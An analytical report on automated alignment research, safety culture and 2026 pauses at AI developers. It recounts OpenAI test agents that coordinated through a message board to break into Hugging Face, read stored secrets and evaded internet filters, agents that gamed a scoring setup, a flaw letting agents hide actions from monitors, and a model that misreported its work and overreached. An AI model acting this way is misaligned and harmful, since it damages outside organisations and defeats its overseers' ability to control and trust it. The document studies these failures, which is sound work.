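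The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers tested safety and capabilities before and after applying each method, which is close to the evidence Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for. However, the capability tests covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so some methods may have damaged other abilities.

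For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average. At the quoted rate of about $4 an hour for each agent, running five agents for that long would cost about $130, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

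Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the agents could see their results and try again, while the human volunteers could not. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If all 150 were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top one would score about eight points too high on average. The volunteers may also not have been the strongest people in the field. Researchers at leading companies have more time and resources, and perhaps stronger incentives.

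The study supports the more modest conclusion that agents can try many more ideas than people can once somebody has built a good test. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten failures.

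The experiments also show why compute is a poor measure of safety effort. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Training with each one takes half an hour on one chip, so training with all of them would take about 800 chip-hours, which a data centre with 10,000 such chips could supply in five minutes. That total leaves out the compute needed to run the agents and test the results, but it is tiny compared with the compute used to train a leading model.

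### Problems without a good test

The agents need a benchmark to aim at, and many safety problems don't have one. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Others may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but worry that it may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Cotton-Barratt had a similar reason for expecting the safety tax to peak when AI becomes mildly superhuman.

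Where no good test exists, people have to judge the work themselves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could fail even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Alignment includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding whether the evidence shows that the next model is safe. An agent could produce a convincing argument with a serious mistake that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe it had a safeguard, which may be more dangerous than knowing it had none.

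Chen and colleagues also caught the agents in the August study cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method and hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

METR's figure of 1.9 for capability still has no equivalent that measures how much AI has accelerated safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mainly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose new measures, including the share of AI research spending that goes on capital. A safety equivalent would be hard to construct because researchers would first have to agree on how to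 score progress across very different hazards.

### Why a larger share may not be enough

Suppose a developer has 100 researchers. A dangerous capability will take 1,400 researcher-months of work. An easy safeguard would take 480 researcher-months and a hard one 1,800. If every safety researcher works on the one safeguard the capability requires, the arrival times are:

| Share of researchers on safety | Capability | Easy safeguard | Hard safeguard |
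|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Month 15 | Month 80 | Month 300 |
| 30% | Month 20 | Month 16 | Month 60 |
| 60% | Month 35 | Month 8 | Month 30 |

If 30% of researchers work on safety, the easy safeguard is ready four months before the capability, and the hard one more than three years after it. A safeguard that needs *S* researcher-months is ready before a capability that needs *C* only if safety's share of researchers is greater than *S*/(*S* + *C*), which is 26% for the easy safeguard and 56% for the hard one. The right percentage therefore varies by hazard, and nobody can estimate *S* for the least understood hazards.

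The table also optimistically assumes that twice as many people finish in half the time, which is unlikely if the work depends on one insight or a long experiment. A real safety team also divides its attention among many hazards, so a developer could have 30% of its researchers on safety but hardly anyone working on the safeguard it will need first.

Automation changes the result even if the shares stay the same. If AI doubled the speed of capability work in the 30% case, the capability would arrive in month 10. The easy safeguard would then come too late unless AI also made safety research more than 1.6 times as fast.

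## Safety culture observed at AI developers

There are too few AI developers for the statistical methods that researchers use on factories and hospitals, but outsiders can still look for signs of safety culture in how a developer behaves. Four signs are fairly easy to observe: staff report problems to people who can act on them, the company protects those who disagree with it, someone can stop the work and does so when necessary, and the company applies the lessons afterwards. In 2026 several developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Their accounts are better evidence about these signs than a published safety policy.

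### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, and were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of them instead used an internal service that supplied them with software as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, so it was an accident, and it harmed an outside company.

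OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has described no wider response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
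| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service | They took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert pointed to ExploitGym | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
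| 20–21 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next |

The main attack took place from 11 to 13 July, two weeks after the June alert, and OpenAI took another week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

### Why the warnings did not join up

The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or see the significance of agents communicating with one another. They treated the episode as a security flaw in one piece of software. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Agents were back on the internet by the first minutes of 8 July.

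This is a good example of structural secrecy, one of the four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues draw from earlier disasters. It is also better evidence than the resignations they cite, because the company admitted that the information did not reach the right people.

OpenAI has not explained why, and says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. Staff may have raised the matter and met indifference, or they may not have thought it worth raising. OpenAI's statements so far are closer to the second possibility. It says that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them can take expertise from several teams. Encouraging staff to speak up would not help much if an engineer sees something that fits no category and does not know whom to tell. Similarly, some of the nurses Lee interviewed did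 not recognise near misses.

Some of the warning signs went unnoticed. While training the main model behind the attack, OpenAI had sometimes unintentionally rewarded it for probing and exploiting its surroundings. This behaviour became more common during one training run, but OpenAI measured the increase only when it reviewed old records after the breach. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had automated monitors reading models' written reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

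### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI announced the breach quickly, although it had been slow to notice it. Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that the incident became public partly because Hugging Face announced it and OpenAI probably felt forced to follow. That is plausible, since Hugging Face had also gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from its own monitoring, and its staff found the stolen credentials themselves before contacting Hugging Face. Hugging Face's announcement made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent, but there is no evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have done so.

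The first announcement left many questions from outside researchers unanswered, including how the models had got out and whether they had colluded (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's 37-page report in August answered many of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it less technical than Hugging Face's July report and noted that it omitted the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. METR supplied part of this missing information, reporting that OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only one specified vulnerability. OpenAI also revised its early account. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, regards such corrections as healthy as long as companies date and explain them.

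OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outside investigators while its own inquiry was still under way. They were due to stay for two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. However, OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also says that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

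The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned fixes. They studied what the agents did and had no mandate to ask why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, so the account of who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months. Barkett and colleagues point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents independently of the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full.

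Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that two Claude models and an internal one had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's and at least three months after the earliest of these tests. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure led others to check their own records or to publish what they already knew. Either would be useful, but a developer that already knew and waited for a rival to disclose first would have a much weaker safety culture than one that had only just checked its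 records.

The legal consequences could discourage further disclosures. In the week OpenAI published its report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents. AI developers don't get the leniency that pilots get for reporting their own mistakes. A state has good reason to investigate a company whose software attacked another company, but companies that expect a subpoena may put less in writing.

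### Who could stop the test

Stopping ExploitGym on 27 June would have been about as safe as aborting a landing on an aircraft carrier. It was an internal test with no customers, so stopping it would only have wasted some computing time and caused a delay. On-call staff had identified the test and considered stopping it, so the problem was probably how they judged the danger, or what they believed the company expected of them, more than a lack of technical means.

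On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models by 23 July, but six days later it found and shut down another copy, which suggests it hadn't known everywhere the models were running.

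OpenAI has since changed the rule so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Barkett and colleagues recommend, whereas before Challenger it fell on the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay the launch. If OpenAI had applied the new rule on 19 July and paged someone at once, staff would have paused the tests about two hours before agents read the secrets. The rule would probably have stopped the June test too, because that alert was real, but only if OpenAI had ranked it among the most severe.

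The rule could still fail if most alerts turn out to be false, because responders will get used to dismissing them. Half an hour is also not long to understand something new. OpenAI is also developing tools to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. An automatic stop is not subject to schedule pressure, but managers still decide how sensitive it is and who may restart the work.

### Dissent and the people who left

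Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone objected to continuing the tests in June or July. The evidence about dissent comes mostly from people who left, and much of it is from 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. When Jan Leike resigned that May, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Techyes reports that an anonymous employee told the Washington Post in July 2024 that OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe.

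Other people left for milder reasons. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for very capable AI, left in October 2024 largely because he wanted to publish more freely. Satisfied employees rarely explain in public why they are staying, so resignation letters overstate how unhappy the staff are. The letters are better evidence of specific facts, such as whether a team received the computing power it had been promised.

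Evidence from former OpenAI employees is incomplete because the company's contracts restricted what they could say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to agree never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. OpenAI dropped it and released former staff from it. Because of these restrictions, the silence of people who left before May 2024 is not evidence of what they thought about OpenAI's safety.

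The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

California has since partly closed this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger they report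 must come from a "catastrophic" risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An engineer who was uneasy about a message board in June would probably have struggled to show a risk of that kind. Near misses usually look minor at the time, so a law with such a high threshold protects few of the reports that could prevent an accident.

Barkett and colleagues propose that staff formally record every safety objection, that managers be required to answer it in writing, and that someone outside the chain of command responsible for the schedule review it. A company could do this without a new law, and the process would leave documents that an investigator could check later. OpenAI's accounts, by contrast, do not show whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone else.

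Speaking out may have become easier. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes *Pacing The Frontier*, a 2026 letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading developers. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it, as eventually did Anthropic's chief executive. This is a striking change from the anonymous signatures of 2024, but it is weak evidence that dissent is safe, because the letter doesn't accuse any employer of anything and employees take little risk by signing the same letter as their bosses.

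An anonymous staff survey would be a better test of safety culture than resignations or open letters because it would include people who neither resign nor sign. No leading developer appears to have published results from a safety climate survey.

### Lessons and software habits

OpenAI admits in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its blog post from the same day says they "should" have. The company promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. It now requires its reasoning monitors to run whenever it trains or tests a model that can use tools and is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It also moved staff to safety and security work and paused some training.

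An outsider with access could check most of these specific commitments, but the claims about how well they work are harder to assess. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it also says it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at catching the behaviour in this incident, so good performance on the same incident proves little. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had in mind when building the monitors.

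The monitors may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers and outside experts had warned that its new model, Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It also described another incident in which OpenAI's agents had run their own message board, this time on a German wiki. OpenAI may therefore have learned from what happened in July and still be falling behind, because its new safeguard depends on being able to monitor its models, which may not be possible with newer ones.

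Software companies may find it hard to build a safety culture. Many of their staff come from universities, where few researchers had to consider whether their work might hurt anyone, or from start-ups that prize speed. Harm from an AI model may also come long after the mistake that caused it, so staff seldom learn from it directly. Checklists and drills help maintain safety habits in other industries, but they are designed for known hazards. People in AI also disagree about which risks are real, which makes it hard for a company to build shared habits for avoiding them. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own.

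OpenAI's response on 5 July fits this argument. Staff took the damaged service offline, preserved the evidence, blocked the flaws, told the supplier and had testing running again within two days. This was good work by the standards of ordinary software engineering, where the habit is to end outages quickly. But before giving the agents another service, a team that regarded their behaviour as the hazard would have wanted to know why they had attacked the first one.

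But software habits also helped. OpenAI's detailed logs let it reconstruct events to the minute. Both companies could model their public reports on the reviews that site reliability engineers write after every failure, a practice Kroll and colleagues admire. Software companies can also change a procedure in weeks, but it will take longer to find out whether anyone at OpenAI would now stop a test on a Saturday, as 27 June was, because something looked merely odd.

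### How outsiders grade the companies

The best-known comparison of developers is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of outside experts grades each company. Fortune (2025) reports that for the December 2025 edition, the panel used public material and survey responses from five of the eight companies.

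The latest edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists its six categories as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) give these results:

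| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F | not given |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests than its rivals and worked with a variety of outside testers. Axios reported the grades on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Within a week, agents taking one of those tests had broken into Hugging Face. The reviewers were grading how much a company tests, and OpenAI did test its models widely. But they could not have learned from a published list of tests that staff had already seen agents escape their restrictions and had let the work continue.

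More generally, the index is a limited measure of safety culture. eWeek points out that the scores combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, and do not certify how safely any model performs. The reviewers also flagged companies' growing military work as a current harm, which may be a fair concern but has little to do with how often a developer has accidents. A company can score higher by publishing detailed policies, however its staff work in practice. The index also has no systematic way to measure whether employees believe their managers are committed to safety, which was the most consistent predictor of injuries in other industries.

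Low grades may be more informative than high ones. Publishing a safety policy and answering a questionnaire takes little effort, so a large company that does neither probably gives safety a low priority. A company that says little in public could still, in principle, be careful in private.

### Why nobody can compare accident rates

After 2026, OpenAI's accident record looks worse than that of developers who have disclosed nothing. Some of those developers may have had no incidents, but others may have missed theirs, as OpenAI did for a week, or chosen not to disclose them. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but a smaller victim might not have, and the public would then have had to rely on the developer to notice and disclose the incident.

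A fair comparison of developers would need the number of incidents per unit of activity, which no developer has published. If one company runs ten million agent tasks a year, has five incidents and discloses four, while another runs one million, has four and discloses one, the public will see four incidents at the first and one at the second. People may conclude that the second company is safer, although its true incident rate is eight times as high.

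Even counting the failures is difficult. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If it launched 30,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face would be 2.3% of them. But those agents recruited one another through the message board, so counting 700 separate failures would be misleading. Counting only one would ignore the agents' use of accounts on other outside services and their attack on OpenAI's own systems a few days later. Airlines can report accidents per million flights because regulators have defined both an accident and a flight. To report a similar rate, AI developers would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and as a run, and then let someone else check the figures.

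## Commitments and pauses tested in practice

Although nobody can yet compare developers' accident rates, their actions can be compared with their promises. Before 2026, several developers had promised to hold a model back if its safeguards were not ready. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons, in some but not all cases after an accident.

### A promise in three parts

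A conditional commitment is a developer's promise not to proceed past a stated capability level until stated safeguards are in place. It applies the sequencing claim to a single company. Like an error budget, it also spares staff from having to win the same argument before every launch. It has three parts:

1. A capability threshold, such as a model's ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon.
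2. A required safeguard, such as security strong enough to prevent the theft of the model.
3. A decision to stop training or releasing the model if the safeguard is missing.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers three developers' policies, all of which set conditions for halting both development and deployment. The policies also include tests meant to reveal a model's full capabilities, because a threshold is useless if a model crosses it unnoticed. Developers can revise the rules as they learn more, which is sensible for a new technology, but it also lets a developer loosen a promise before it becomes hard to keep.

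Suppose a model has crossed a threshold without the required safeguard. If tests detect the capability 80% of the time, staff then recognise 80% of the time that the safeguard is inadequate, and executives then stop the work 80% of the time, the promised pause happens in only 51% of such cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Perfect tests would raise that only to 64%, because staff could still misjudge the safeguard and executives could still decide not to stop.

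### Anthropic's promise and its revision

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

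That promise did not depend on how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic was. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access.

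Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a short Russian summary of Anthropic's announcement, lists three shortcomings: capability thresholds had turned out vaguer than the company expected, regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels alone.

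The vagueness is a defect because a rule that takes effect at a threshold is hard to apply if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. A bigger problem is that the highest levels are hard for one company to meet alone. If no single company can achieve the required security, promising to stop until it does means stopping indefinitely while others carry on. Gan's model supports that worry, since the total risk falls much less when only one developer slows down. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is when the leader cuts precautions in the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

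The newsletter Transformer headlined its February article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, describes a related objection its author made in June, when Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. That is a little too harsh. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a safe pace because each is ready to speed up if the other does. But this requires the firms to see how fast their rivals are going, and AI developers mostly can't.

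Barkett and colleagues suggested that a policy's revision history could show whether a developer is learning or drifting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from 2026. By that test, version 3.0 is mixed. Anthropic found through using the policy that its thresholds were vague, which looks like learning, but making the promise to pause depend on the company's lead is a concession to competition. The change would be easier to defend if Anthropic had said how large a "significant" lead is and who measures it.

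The earlier policy had effects that outlasted the promise. According to MarketNews' summary, it led Anthropic to activate stronger protections in May 2025 and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A voluntary promise can therefore help even if the company later weakens it, provided lawmakers copy the useful parts first.

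### OpenAI's thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the first version's separate thresholds for deploying a model and for training it further. That distinction matters for accidents because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. The company made its rules partly dependent on rivals before Anthropic did so in version 3.0. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach and published a separate document on how its practices met new laws in California and Europe.

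Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the framework's top threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

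Reaching the highest level therefore led to a restricted release, with no lasting halt. This is consistent with a conditional commitment if the restrictions were good enough, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were. The restrictions also mainly address misuse by customers, and would do little to prevent an accident during internal testing, where staff need the full capabilities.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for the company's own reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any such run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called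 full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and it doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives more details:

- Several senior people would review each case, such as the head of the research team, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run.
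- The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.
- If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.
- Staff would keep track of everything that used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data for another model, so that they could undo its effects.

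These proposals fit the evidence from other industries better than a general promise to put safety first. The performance reviews address the IAEA advisers' concern that managers rewarded only for output will hide problems. An automatic pause would work even if the person on call was asleep or afraid to interrupt an expensive run. The vetoes are less independent than they look, because everyone who holds one works for a company that wants the run to continue. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought that implementing it fully would be a huge improvement on current practice.

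OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders would need to read the safety cases to know whether the arguments are good.

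OpenAI then suggested a different kind of threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a post of 30 November in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

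Developers can measure perplexity continuously during training, before anyone has designed a test for a particular danger. But companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and calculate perplexity in the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a model could become more dangerous without approaching the threshold. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which would have to catch such cases.

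### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's August pauses followed the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

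OpenAI's September pause was wider. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report from October, supports Press Trust of India's account.

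Anthropic began its longest stoppage without an accident prompting it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The table shows where things stood in early December.

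| Developer and what stopped | Trigger | How long | Condition for resuming | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face breach in July | Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI's own safety standards | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same breach | Until 28 August | OpenAI's own safety standards | OpenAI restarted the run, and had another incident on 20 September |
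| Anthropic: external cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Came after its models broke into other organisations during tests | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | None reported | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | At most 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
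| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and overreach than in GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI was still holding it back in mid-November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI planned further training from the same base model |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | The delay continues |
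| Anthropic: general release of some new models | Inadequate filters against misuse | No end date announced | Better filters | The hold was in place at the end of November |

OpenAI restarted its largest run 23 days before the September incident. The incident shows that the safeguards OpenAI considered sufficient in late August did not cover all its training. It doesn't prove that restarting the run was a mistake, because the company has not said that the agent involved came from that run.

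During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software relies on, so the search also made other companies safer. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders had no chance to comment beforehand. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

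### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. These faults resemble those behind the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went far beyond their instructions.

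This is the clearest case in 2026 of safety tests changing a release plan. The tests found a problem, staff reported it, and the company accepted the result less than a month after releasing the previous model. The case would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had given up something customers wanted. Altman described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for the decision as well as a safety reason.

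OpenAI also planned to train another version from the same base model as the one it withheld. This is reasonable if the faults came from the withheld version's later training, but if they came from the base model, further training could make them harder to detect in the next version.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the delay to better protect its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to copy. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, although that count is a poor measure of how dangerous they were. Smaller research projects continued, so capability research slowed but did not stop.

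Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the training delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of safety culture than a pause after an accident, when a company must repair its reputation. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

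Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. Its author still believes the company delayed something, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, and Amodei's essay presented it five weeks later as a safety measure, though both descriptions can be true. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose on the day of the essay, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, which would have pushed the price up anyway.

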